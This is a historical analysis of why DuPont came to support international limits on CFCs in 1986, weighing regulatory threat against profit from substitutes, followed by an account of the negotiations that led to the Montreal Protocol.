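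The policy was cautious. The Alliance supported "a negotiated global limit on the future rate of growth" of production capacity for fully halogenated CFCs, which are long-lived and contain no hydrogen. It also wanted voluntary conservation and more research on substitutes. The limit would still let capacity grow, but more slowly, and output could grow faster than capacity where plants were partly idle, as in Europe. Barnett claimed the policy would eliminate the "worst case" scenarios.

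Falkner writes instead that DuPont took the lead among the producers and single-handedly broke up the industry's united front against international limits. His account is misleading about the order of events, since the American lobby had already moved, but fairer about who was behind the move, because DuPont had helped to create the Alliance and Steed was working closely with its director. Because DuPont waited for the Alliance, it did not appear to be abandoning its customers.

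### The statement of 26 September

DuPont's text was less than two printed pages long. Joseph Glas, director of the Freon division, signed it and sent it out with a letter dated 26 September 1986.

Glas began by defending the company's earlier position. He said it had seemed safe to wait because scientists expected any ozone loss to be gradual, DuPont thought the main questions could be answered fairly soon, and world CFC production was not growing. He cited measurements showing "no persistent change in total global atmospheric ozone over the last 20 years". This was defensible, since a global average could stay steady despite a large seasonal loss over one continent. But he did not mention the ozone hole, the most worrying observation anyone had made, which Farman and colleagues had reported sixteen months earlier. When the journal Environmental Conservation printed the statement, its editor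 added a footnote directing readers to a comment by Rowland and to a statement from the American Antarctic expedition. According to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, a DuPont spokesman did give the Antarctic losses as a reason for the new policy.

Glas maintained DuPont's position that CFC emissions at current levels posed no immediate hazard to health or the environment.

His argument about growth was new. He argued that science could not yet "define with certainty a safe CFC-emissions growth-rate", and that all the models predicted significant ozone loss if high growth continued until emissions were three to five times their current level. At 3% annual growth, emissions triple in 37 years and reach five times their starting level in 54. At 7%, the recent rate, this takes only 16 and 24 years.

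For a decade, DuPont had responded to uncertainty by asking for more time, because it thought the answers were close. Glas now wrote that resolving the key questions "could take decades", so it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" in the meantime. He gave CFCs' contribution to the greenhouse effect, which he considered just as uncertain, as a further reason.

Glas wanted the limit to be international, citing trade and fairness between countries. DuPont supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention to limit worldwide emissions. This commitment mattered most to governments because their negotiators were due to meet in Geneva that December.

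DuPont also asked the EPA to use regulatory negotiation, in which an agency and the affected parties agree on a draft rule before the agency publishes it. The committee would include CFC producers and users, environmental groups and federal agencies. Its conclusions could guide the State Department in the treaty talks and provide the basis for "any further US regulation consistent with international agreements". The proposal would have given DuPont a say in both the treaty and the domestic rule. It also implied that American rules should follow from the treaty, although the court's timetable required the EPA to decide by November 1987 with or without a treaty.

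Finally, Glas wrote that companies could introduce substitutes in volume in roughly five years if the necessary incentives existed. They needed that long to complete toxicity tests, build factories and change the equipment that used the chemicals. Besides CFC-22, which was already on sale, Rowland pointed to a chemical now called HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine and behaves much like CFC-12. Several companies had patents related to it, but no one was yet making it on a large scale.

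DuPont offered to share its updated review of the substitutes with the EPA and its customers. But the five-year estimate was probably the most useful part of the statement for anyone who wanted stricter rules, because the world's largest CFC maker had said that the main obstacle was a lack of incentives. Governments could create those incentives by restricting CFCs.

Even CFC-22, the most readily available substitute, was contentious. In December, Wirth (1986) presented negotiators in Geneva with a statement from environmental groups that called for sharp and rapid reductions in eleven gases, including CFC-22.

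### The limits of DuPont's offer

Glas did not propose a phaseout or a cut below current emissions. He gave no figure for the limit, no start date and no list of the chemicals it should cover. DuPont made no promise about its own output and did not support a new American rule that would apply regardless of what other countries did.

The word "limit" was ambiguous. Steed and McFarland had recommended holding production where it was, and Glas's doubts about "permitting continued growth" suggest a similar view. But a treaty that only slowed the growth of emissions would also have limited them. DuPont's public position was therefore compatible with its scientists' recommendation but did not commit the company to it. Both fell far short of the 85% cut that EPA officials were discussing.

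DuPont also did not invoke its 1975 pledge to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they threatened health. Glas maintained that there was no immediate hazard, so the company could support a treaty and still say that the evidence had not met the pledge's condition.

DuPont held to this for the next year. When governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a company spokeswoman said the treaty did not need to impose cutbacks because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. She also said that alternatives would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and that DuPont could not begin producing them for five to seven years, a longer wait than Glas had estimated a year earlier.

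## Why DuPont changed position

DuPont gave scientific reasons for its change of position, but it may also have feared strict American rules, hoped to replace a poor business with a better one, or wanted to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits. More than one of these motives can be true, but they have different implications for other companies. A firm that gives way to a threat from its own government will do so only while the threat lasts, whereas a firm that expects to profit from regulation might support it without being threatened.

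### DuPont's own account

Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had evolved with the best available scientific information. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in the late 1980s, recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act." Another DuPont official told Congress that no one had discussed the cost during the week in March 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs.

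Much of this testimony is about 1988, when scientists had good evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone. It is less informative about 1986, when they still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole and Glas himself saw no immediate hazard. DuPont did have the review by Steed and McFarland in 1986, but it could have run the same calculation a year or so earlier, because it already had the production figures.

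Still, Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a detailed history of ozone policy, supports the scientific explanation. In a reply published by Grist, he wrote that the American industry's 1986 endorsement of mild international controls was "all about responding to scientific evidence for the risk" and had nothing to do with the availability of substitutes.

Alarming science had not changed DuPont's position before. When the National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss to 16.5% in 1979, DuPont responded by organising a lobby. Its managers may have found an assessment by 150 scientists from many countries more convincing than a single American report, or their own scientists' calculations may have persuaded them. But new findings also made regulation more likely, which could have changed DuPont's position even if its managers were no more worried about ozone than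 before. Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone hole "a political trigger", regardless of what scientists could then prove about its cause.

### Reputation and liability

The best evidence that DuPont cared about its reputation also comes from 1988. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that other producers would announce their withdrawal from CFCs if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to go first and get most of the public credit. *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) retells a story Glas told the New York Times about giving his family the news. His children said "Dad, that's fantastic," and he said it felt good to be doing something important.

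In September 1986 DuPont let the Alliance speak first, and its own statement was short, technical and free of promises about its output, which suggests it was not seeking public approval. Public pressure was also weaker than one might expect. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88, a few months after the Montreal Protocol, in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems and fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. Consumers had hurt DuPont in 1975 by turning against spray cans, but by 1986 most American spray cans contained no CFCs, and refrigerators, which still used them, would have been much harder to boycott.

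Maxwell and Briscoe do not report that DuPont feared lawsuits, though such a fear is plausible in principle. A plaintiff with skin cancer would have had to show that ozone loss caused the cancer and that DuPont's CFCs, among those made by some twenty companies, caused the ozone loss. A company worried mainly about being sued would also have been safer saying nothing in 1986.

### The threat of American rules

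Steed and Fay expected strict domestic regulation unless the industry acted to prevent it. Rules that applied only in the United States were the worst outcome for DuPont because they would leave its European rivals free to carry on as before, as the aerosol ban had.

Much of what DuPont did over the next year fits this explanation. According to the Greenpeace pamphlet *Du Pont*, the company told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The EPA wanted a phaseout within about ten years, while DuPont's officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the officials preferred a watered-down treaty to American rules that would have required a faster phaseout. DuPont's support for the treaty also depended on assurances from American officials that it would not give European producers an advantage.

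DuPont's research on substitutes also rose and fell with the threat of regulation. In the account Grist published, Parson says comprehensive regulation was a real threat for only a few months near the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency. When that threat receded, DuPont and the other producers closed their substitutes programmes within a year. The threat returned in 1986, and DuPont decided to revive its programme that year, according to Falkner.

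The threat of regulation was harder to defeat in 1986 than in 1980, when DuPont fought it. In 1980 the EPA was acting on its own initiative, an upcoming election could change its leadership, and DuPont had a fair chance of winning. By 1986 a court had set a deadline, the agency's own studies made a refusal to regulate hard to defend, and a Republican head of the EPA wanted controls.

Steed and Fay may have overestimated the danger, since the EPA could still have decided against new rules, but DuPont would have acted on what its managers believed. The evidence for those beliefs calls for some caution, because it comes from an article published eleven years later with the help of DuPont officials. Still, trying to head off regulation is a less flattering motive than following the science, so the officials had no obvious reason to invent it.

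### Profit from substitutes

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had a commercial reason to change position. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodities that earned little, while the substitutes would be speciality chemicals, sold in smaller volumes at higher margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to cost customers 5 to 10 times as much. Making them required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so only a few large companies could compete. DuPont was good at this sort of development and had already done some of the work.

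If substitutes sold for five times the price of CFCs, DuPont could sell one-fifth of the tonnage and take in the same revenue. Its profit would not necessarily be the same, because the substitutes also cost much more to make. DuPont's public estimate of the price in 1987 was also lower.

DuPont needed governments to create a market at such prices. Maxwell and Briscoe thought that customers would accept the increase if everyone had to pay it, because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner. Customers mainly worried that the change would come before new equipment was ready, or would make existing equipment useless.

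Two remarks by Glas show that he noticed the market opportunity, but neither shows why DuPont changed its position in 1986. The Greenpeace pamphlet quotes him as saying that with 70% of a $3 billion business about to be "regulated out of existence", there was "a tremendous market potential". In 1988 he spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market", presumably meaning pounds of product. The 1988 remark came after the treaty, and the other also seems to date from a time when deep cuts were already on the way. An executive whose main product is about to disappear will naturally promote its replacement, whatever the reason for the company's earlier change of position.

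A more serious problem is that DuPont asked for so little. Maxwell and Briscoe say it decided "to support a CFC ban", but in 1986 it supported only a limit on emissions. A limit set at or above the current level would have left CFCs with nearly all of their existing market. According to Parson, DuPont and the other American firms "screamed bloody murder" during the treaty negotiations, insisting that they had never agreed to 50% cuts and that the alternatives were unproven. They felt they were being punished for accepting some regulation.

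Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the producers saw a freeze as a first step. A refrigerator maker planning to expand would not keep using a coolant that might run short, so even a cap would push customers towards alternatives. DuPont also had good reason to want regulation to start slowly, because if governments forced customers to give up CFCs before it had substitutes to sell, those customers might redesign their products and never come back.

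This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because DuPont's support for a cap and its opposition to deep cuts both count as evidence of the same plan. A forecast or investment proposal from before September 1986 could help confirm the theory, but Maxwell and Briscoe do not cite one.

### The patent story

A popular version of the profit explanation is that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents on them had expired. *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, as saying in 1990 that the industry backed the treaty because it set a schedule for phasing out chemicals whose patents had expired and gave companies an equal chance to sell new, more profitable ones. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced them.

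Patent expiry doesn't explain why DuPont changed its position when it did. Officials might well deny a patent motive even if there were one, but the dates support their denial. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date they were granted, so patents on compounds discovered in the 1920s would have expired by about 1950. By the 1970s Allied, ICI and others were selling the same products as DuPont. Patents on manufacturing methods could have lasted longer, but no one seems to have named one that was important to the business and expired shortly before 1986.

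The part of the story that remains is that CFCs were an old, low-margin commodity, which Maxwell and Briscoe already argue. DuPont could not expect a monopoly on the replacements either. The first patents on HCFCs and HFCs typically date from the 1930s (Dugoua, 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*). Companies could still patent new ways of making or using the compounds, but DuPont was not the only one doing so. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI, 1982) obtained a Canadian patent on a way of making tetrafluoroethane, now sold as HFC-134a, after first applying for a British patent on the method in May 1977.

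### Whether substitutes existed in 1986

The profit explanation depends partly on how close DuPont was to having CFC substitutes to sell. Parson and Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies science policy, argued publicly about this in 2011.

Parson argued that the agreed cuts in CFCs led companies to prove that substitutes would work, and he rejected the common belief that CFCs were easy to regulate because substitutes were ready. In his account, any competent chemist in 1974 could have named a couple of dozen promising compounds, and within a few years the main producers knew how to synthesise them. But in 1979 DuPont reported serious problems with every one. They would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and take ten years of research to develop. The advances that proved they would work came after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by 50%, and most of those advances came from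 early 1988 onwards.

Pielke (2011), in *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken*, called these claims "way overstated". DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. It also applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after the treaty. Pielke argued that DuPont supported regulation mainly because it had an economic opportunity, which would not have existed without substitutes. He added that if Parson were right, the industry would have started work no earlier than 1986 and had products replacing CFCs within three years, which would make the problem technologically trivial.

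That last argument does not refute Parson, because he did not say that the work began in 1986 and he described the research of the 1970s himself. But his account also has a weak point. He says that at an EPA workshop in mid-1986 DuPont repeated "exactly the same message" as in 1979, and that environmentalists and officials made it sound more hopeful. Yet by his own summary DuPont had spoken of ten years in 1979, and in September 1986 Glas wrote of roughly five. Either the company had become more optimistic or it was counting different things.

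Most of the disagreement about substitutes comes from not distinguishing whether one was known in the laboratory, tested, or on sale in quantity. HFC-134a had been known for decades and was a serious candidate from 1976. In March 1988 DuPont and Allied-Signal expected safety tests on their leading candidates to take at least another five years, and Steed told the Los Angeles Times that for HFC-134a "there aren't any guarantees." A promising replacement for a CFC-based electronics solvent had recently proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. In February 1989 DuPont was still filing patent applications for new ways of making HFC-134a, including Gumprecht's *Process for Manufacture of 1,1,1,2-Tetrafluoroethane*. That year it announced that commercial production would begin by the end of 1990.

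The tests were slow because they had to detect the effects of lifetime exposure. Hembra (1989) described the three stages to Congress for its investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*. The first two look for harm from single and repeated exposures and can be finished within a year. The last looks for cancer and other effects of lifetime exposure, including effects on later generations, and takes three to four years. A producer would decide whether to go ahead only after the last stage.

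| Substitute | Known in the laboratory by 1986 | Testing | On sale in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCFC-22 | Yes | Already in wide use, though its toxicity limited new uses | Yes, but it could replace CFC-12 only in redesigned equipment |
| HCFC-142b | Yes | Tried in aerosols by 1976; flammable | Small-scale production only |
| HFC-134a | Yes | Safety tests unfinished in 1988 | No; DuPont planned to start by the end of 1990 |
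| HCFC-141b | Yes | Customers were testing samples in 1989; flammability was a concern | No; DuPont announced plans for a plant in 1988 |
| HCFC-123 | Yes | Customers were testing samples in 1989 | No; DuPont had a pilot plant in 1989 |

Parson is therefore right that in 1986 no one could buy adequate substitutes for CFCs in many of their main uses, including car air conditioning, and Pielke is right that the leading candidate had been known for years. According to UNEP, a speaker for the European aerosol trade told the Leesburg workshop in September 1986 that the availability and safety of chemical substitutes were unknown.

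European producers suspected that DuPont was hiding a breakthrough. Parson traces the published version of this theory to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. His description matches an article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, so Maxwell may have helped spread the theory. If so, he later moved away from it, since his article with Briscoe credits DuPont with only "limited" progress.

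Dugoua tested this theory by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes. If companies had been hiding inventions, they should have rushed to patent them before competitors did once the treaty made them valuable, causing a sudden jump after 1987. Instead, patenting was low and flat until 1987 and then rose gradually. To allow for other causes, Dugoua compared the substitutes with industrial air pollutants unrelated to ozone, and estimated that the treaty increased patents on substitutes by about 400%. Choosing the comparison group differently gave an increase of about 135%. Both estimates support Parson's view that most of the innovation followed the treaty. Patent counts could miss a single important discovery, but it would be odd for DuPont to have made one and still be unsure in 1988 whether HFC-134a was safe.

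Profit could still have been a motive in 1986, because DuPont's decision depended on what it expected to be able to sell, not on what it already had. A company that believed it was five years from production could still expect a new market. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who thought that substitutes depended on regulation, but that many people believed regulation also depended on "the promise of substitutes". Parson himself says that the more hopeful view of substitutes in 1986 helped the negotiations a little.

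Pielke's dates create a problem for his conclusion, though. DuPont already knew about HFC-134a in 1980, when it helped to organise the Alliance to fight regulation, so that knowledge can't by itself explain why the company changed position in 1986.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the threat of domestic rules and the prospect of profit can lead to the same decision. It assumes that a firm cares only about its expected profits and has to choose whether to support a global rule. The quantities are:

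- q₁ and q₀, the chances that governments reach agreement with and without the firm's support;
- G, its profits under a global rule;
- D, its profits if only its own government imposes rules;
- N, its profits if there are no rules;
- d, the chance of domestic rules if the talks fail;
- c, the cost of breaking ranks with customers and other producers.

If the talks fail, the firm can expect dD + (1 − d)N. This is its fallback, F. With its support, its expected profits are q₁G + (1 − q₁)F − c. Without its support, they are q₀G + (1 − q₀)F. Subtracting one from the other shows that the firm should support the rule if

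(q₁ − q₀) × [G − (dD + (1 − d)N)] > c

The firm compares the global rule with its fallback, multiplies the difference by how much its support matters, and checks whether the result is worth the trouble of breaking with the rest of its industry.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm earns 100 with no rules, 80 under a global rule and 20 under domestic rules alone. Its support raises the chance of agreement by 0.3, and breaking with the rest of the industry costs it 5.

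| G | d | Fallback | Expected gain before the cost of breaking ranks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.1 | 92 | 0.3 × (80 − 92) = −3.6 | Opposes |
| 80 | 0.4 | 68 | 0.3 × (80 − 68) = 3.6 | Stays silent |
| 80 | 0.6 | 52 | 0.3 × (80 − 52) = 8.4 | Supports |
| 120 | 0 | 100 | 0.3 × (120 − 100) = 6 | Supports |

With G at 80, the firm does worse under the global rule than with no rules at all, but it still supports the rule once the chance of domestic regulation passes about 0.46. The threat of domestic regulation can therefore be enough to win the firm's support without any profit from substitutes. With G at 120, the firm supports the global rule whatever the chance of domestic regulation.

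When the chance of domestic rules is between 0.25 and 0.46, the firm would be better off with a treaty, but not by enough to justify breaking ranks. It therefore stays silent, which could easily be mistaken for opposition. If breaking ranks did it no harm, the firm would speak up as soon as the chance passed 0.25. DuPont probably reduced this harm a good deal by working through the Alliance and letting it go first.

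The firm's support also has to make agreement sufficiently more likely. If it raised the chance of agreement by only 0.1, the gain at d = 0.6 would be 2.8, which is less than the cost. A small producer might therefore stay silent even if a dominant one in the same commercial position would speak up.

The threat of domestic rules has to be severe as well as likely. If those rules would leave the firm with 60 instead of 20, it would support the treaty only if their probability were above about 0.92.

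The model treats the global rule as fixed, but a firm that joins early may be able to shape the rule and so raise G. The model also leaves out the firm's own lobbying, which can change the chance of domestic rules. And if managers care about the damage their product does, the condition needs another term. Even without that term, science affects the decision, because alarming findings make domestic rules more likely. The discovery of the ozone hole could have changed DuPont's position in this way even if its managers had no opinion about what had caused it.

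### Rivals' costs and scarcity profits

Even without new products, regulation can raise a firm's profits if it increases rivals' costs more than the firm's own. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a rule adds $10 a tonne to a large producer's costs and $30 to those of small producers, and the market price rises by $20. The large producer then earns $10 more on every tonne it sells, and the small ones earn $10 less.

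CFC substitutes could favor large producers because much of the expense of safety testing and process development is the same however much a company sells, and a producer with a large market share can spread it over more sales. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers from the treaty because they could not compete in the new markets.

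It is less clear that DuPont wanted to hurt its large European rivals. They suspected that it did, but ICI and Atochem had their own research laboratories and substitute programmes. DuPont wanted assurances from American officials to stop the Europeans from gaining an advantage over it. It seems to have been more worried about repeating the experience of 1978 than intent on harming its rivals.

Quotas can also raise profits, because limiting output raises the price and a producer that receives its quota for free keeps the difference. In August 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty's cuts could bring CFC makers $7.2 billion in added profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. Steed replied that DuPont did not expect a windfall and that fees to recover one would only slow the development of alternatives.

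The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) explained how the windfall would arise. The EPA planned to give tradable permits to the five American producers, and fewer to importers, in proportion to their 1986 business. A new competitor would have to buy permits from existing holders, and a company with a large share of them could hold some back to push up the price. The staff warned that free permits could also weaken the incentive to innovate, and recommended auctioning them so the government would receive their value.

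They listed three conditions that could reduce or eliminate the windfall: much higher costs per tonne at lower volumes, heavy losses on plants with no other use, or customers who bought much less when prices rose. They did not know whether any of these held for CFCs. DuPont's costs per tonne probably did rise as its output fell. But many customers had little choice in the short run and spent only a small part of their budgets on CFCs, so prices could rise a lot before demand fell much. Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate that holding output at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000%. That would bring them close to the expected price of the substitutes, which makes sense because customers would pay more for scarce CFCs until switching became cheaper.

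These profits may have added to the appeal of regulation, but they don't explain DuPont's change of mind well. *Allocating Chlorofluorocarbon Permits* (Palmer and Quinn, 1981) had already examined who would gain and lose if the EPA gave away or auctioned CFC permits, when DuPont was still fighting such regulations. A US-only quota might have been less profitable than a worldwide one, because customers could import goods made with CFCs. DuPont also had no guarantee in 1986 that governments would use quotas or give them away, and DuPont did not ask for this in its own statement.

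### Telling threat from profit

The two motives in the model differ in whether the firm expects to earn more under a global rule than with no rules. Internal forecasts from the summer of 1986 would show which motive DuPont had if they compared its profits under a treaty, under American rules alone and without regulation. Otherwise, one has to infer the motive from how the company behaved.

A firm that supports a treaty only because of a threat should lose interest when the threat recedes, while one that expects to profit from the treaty should still want it. After 1980 DuPont dropped its substitutes research and kept arguing for delay. Its fight against the EPA shows only that it disliked American rules, but Falkner writes that leading producers, including DuPont, had at first opposed a binding international regime too. That suggests DuPont did not yet expect to earn more under one, although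 no such treaty was close and the question may have seemed hypothetical.

The two motives also imply different views about how strict the rules should be. A firm threatened with stricter domestic rules wants the weakest treaty that will prevent them, which fairly describes DuPont's position in 1986 and 1987. A firm developing substitutes would want stricter rules as soon as it could supply the substitutes. In 1991, as its new plants came into operation, DuPont urged the EPA to speed up the phaseout. But governments had already agreed to end CFC production by then, so this doesn't show that DuPont had wanted to end it five years earlier.

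Another approach is to compare DuPont with ICI, which had roughly similar prospects in substitutes but faced little threat at home. ICI had patented its own route to HFC-134a, and Maxwell and Briscoe think it and the other large European producers shared DuPont's long-term interest in a market for substitutes. But the European industry accepted limits only reluctantly in early 1987, and only if they left room for output to grow. If the prospect of selling substitutes had been enough to change a producer's position, ICI should have been as willing as DuPont to accept limits. The comparison isn't perfect, because European companies still had their aerosol customers and had more to lose from a cap.

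On this evidence, the threat of American rules explains the timing of DuPont's reversal better than the prospect of profit from substitutes does. DuPont had known about the main substitutes for years, but new science and the lawsuit made the threat much more credible between 1984 and 1986. The hope of selling substitutes probably made a treaty easier to accept, and it became more important once governments had agreed to cut CFC production and DuPont had begun to invest heavily.

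## From DuPont's statement to the Montreal Protocol, 1986 to 1987

DuPont asked in September 1986 for an international limit on CFC emissions, without saying how strict it should be. A year later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production and consumption in half by the end of the 1990s. DuPont had resisted cuts of that size all year, so the treaty went further than the company wanted. But American producers no longer opposed every limit, which may have made it easier for governments to agree.

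### The customers

DuPont had won over its customers through the Alliance, as Maxwell and Briscoe describe. These companies could accept a cap fairly easily because it did not cut the supplies their existing equipment needed. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, cites a 1988 estimate by Fay, the Alliance's director, that American equipment worth more than $100 billion depended on CFCs or a suitable replacement. An international cap also suited manufacturers who competed with imports. If the United States alone had restricted CFCs, foreign makers of refrigerators and air conditioners could have kept using the chemicals cheaply.

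Their support was probably more passive than the Alliance's membership of about 500 companies suggests. Falkner writes that most industries using CFCs took no active part in the controversy until after governments had signed the treaty. Even then, many assumed the producers would find replacements or that regulators would give them enough time.

DuPont's Joe Steed also tried to persuade other chemical producers through their trade association. By 1987 American industry wanted governments to freeze CFCs as early as possible, according to a US State Department options paper. One likely reason is that European plants had idle capacity, which an early freeze at 1986 levels would stop them from using.

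This went further than the Alliance's policy of September 1986, which had asked only for slower growth in capacity. But American producers still opposed cuts, and DuPont was telling Congress that there was no crisis requiring the United States to regulate alone.

### Washington asks for more than DuPont offered

The United States had sought international controls before DuPont supported them. In 1984 it joined Canada and the Nordic countries in proposing worldwide restrictions, mainly on aerosols. These countries became known as the Toronto Group, after an informal meeting that Canada had hosted (Haas 1992, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*). The EEC preferred a cap on production capacity like the one it already had. Each side proposed the rule that would cost its own producers least, and the talks ended in 1985 without an agreement on limits.

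The next American proposal was much more ambitious. On 28 November 1986, nine weeks after DuPont's statement, the US Department of State authorised its negotiators to seek an early freeze on the combined emissions of the most damaging chemicals, followed by scheduled reductions until the only emissions left came from limited uses with no commercially available substitute. Officials understood this to mean an eventual cut of as much as 95%. Regular scientific reviews could change the schedule or the list of chemicals.

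EPA officials had been discussing an 85% reduction in the spring of 1986, so the idea of deep cuts did not come from DuPont. But DuPont may have made it look more practical. The American plan exempted uses for which no substitute was on sale, and DuPont had just said that substitutes were roughly five years away. Maxwell and Briscoe think this concession, which DuPont made while asking for something far milder, greatly strengthened the case for a phaseout.

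Congress was also pressing for strict rules. The Senate passed a resolution calling for a strong treaty with an automatic 50% cut in production. Senator John Chafee had introduced legislation on CFCs, and when he asked at a hearing in May 1987 whether it had helped in the talks, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said it had.

Negotiators met in Geneva in December 1986, in Vienna in February 1987 and in Geneva again in late April. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, led the April session. In *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (1987), Assistant Secretary of State Negroponte credited him with bringing governments within reach of agreement. The session produced a draft known as the chairman's text, which proposed a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20% cut and then a further cut of 30 percentage points.

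### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

Staff at some of the agencies concerned had approved the American negotiators' instructions, but early in 1987 more senior officials began to question those instructions. The matter went to the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese, because a treaty would require new domestic rules.

Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, led the opponents, with allies in the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the budget office and the White House science office. *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (National Security Archive, 2024) collects the internal documents. In February Paul Gigot, who worked for the council, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified reducing CFCs. He favoured a freeze, and warned that the administration might penalise American industry or find itself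 allied with West Germany's Green Party.

In April the US Department of State wanted a senior official to telephone Hodel and three other sceptics before an interagency meeting. If anyone made the calls, they did not end the argument. In May the Domestic Policy Council's executive secretary wrote in *Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (Bledsoe, 1987) that the president could take up the issue in mid-June if necessary. The council met on 20 May without reaching a decision. *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone* (Council on Environmental Quality, 1987), a memorandum written that day, described the American position as consistent with the chairman's text. But *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987) reported that the agencies were still deeply divided.

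George Shultz, the secretary of state, then wrote to Meese that backing away from the draft would damage the country's credibility and could lead to "unilateral U.S. controls". Without a treaty, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, which would hurt American companies. Steed and Fay had feared the same thing a year earlier.

Hodel recommended against signing an agreement and suggested that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, according to Time's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan*. After a day of ridicule, he said this was only one of several options.

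The president's Council of Economic Advisers had more influence. It had at first doubted that regulation was wise, but in May it estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. The further cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worthwhile. These figures left out non-fatal cancers and cataracts.

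About 93% of the lives saved came from the freeze and the first cut, so an official could accept the economists' figures and still think the further cut could wait. The figures were also very uncertain, because they relied on EPA projections that ran to 2165. In *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, DeCanio (2003) finds that economic arguments played a significant part in the American decision to lead the negotiations. He adds that officials knew the answer also depended on ethical judgements about how to value risks to life and weigh the interests of later generations.

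Reagan met the Domestic Policy Council on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." The council gave him a list of options showing which agencies supported each one, and by 24 June he had initialled his choices.

| Question | Reagan's choice | Agencies that supported it | Other agencies' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1986 levels | Yes | All | None |
| 20% cut, about 1992 | Automatic, unless two-thirds of the treaty's members vote to stop it | State, EPA, Justice, Health, Energy, the trade representative and the environmental council; Commerce and Defense, except for CFC-113 | Interior wanted a vote before any cut; the science office wanted no scheduled cut |
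| Further 30-point cut, about 1996 | Automatic, unless two-thirds of the members vote to stop it | State and EPA | Six agencies wanted a vote before the cut; Interior, Commerce and the science office wanted no scheduled cut |
| Credit for the 1978 aerosol ban | No | State, EPA, Justice, Health, Energy and the trade representative | Interior, the environmental council and the science office wanted credit |
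| Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty | Yes | State, EPA, Justice, Interior, Health, Energy, the trade representative and the science office | Commerce wanted them only as a last resort |

Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA on the further cut, against nine other agencies. The two had argued that a treaty with only a 20% cut might be worse than none, because it would give a false impression that governments had done enough. Most of the other agencies thought governments should see the results of later scientific reviews first.

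His decision on credits also went against American producers' interests, because a credit for the aerosol ban would have let the United States make smaller cuts later. Other countries had already rejected the idea because the United States was still the largest consumer of CFCs, and the State Department thought that insisting on it would stall the talks.

It is not clear why Reagan decided as he did between 18 and 24 June. Benedick gave Shultz most of the credit. The National Security Archive thinks the economists' analysis must also have mattered, and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives. The list of options included a warning that American restrictions without a treaty would disadvantage the country's businesses, but did not mention DuPont or the Alliance.

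### European producers and governments

European producers were slow to follow DuPont, which they suspected of hiding a breakthrough in substitutes. In January 1987 their technical committee set out its own view of the ozone problem, and the industry reluctantly accepted a limit that allowed some growth.

Europe's use of CFCs in aerosols helps explain this reluctance. McDonald reports that aerosols made up about 53% of the EEC's consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986. Governments could therefore meet a 50% cut almost entirely by ending a use that already had cheap alternatives. This made the treaty easier for Europe as a whole than for the United States, where most of the remaining uses were harder to replace.

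But a cut could still be expensive for Europe's chemical companies, even if it cost consumers little. Spray-can makers would probably switch to hydrocarbons, as they had in the United States, rather than buy new fluorocarbons from ICI or Atochem. European producers would then lose about half of their home market, with little prospect of winning it back.

Falkner writes that Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations and then accepted it more or less grudgingly. Its parent company, Elf Aquitaine, was 58% state-owned in 1989. France signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, despite opposition from a large national producer with close ties to the state.

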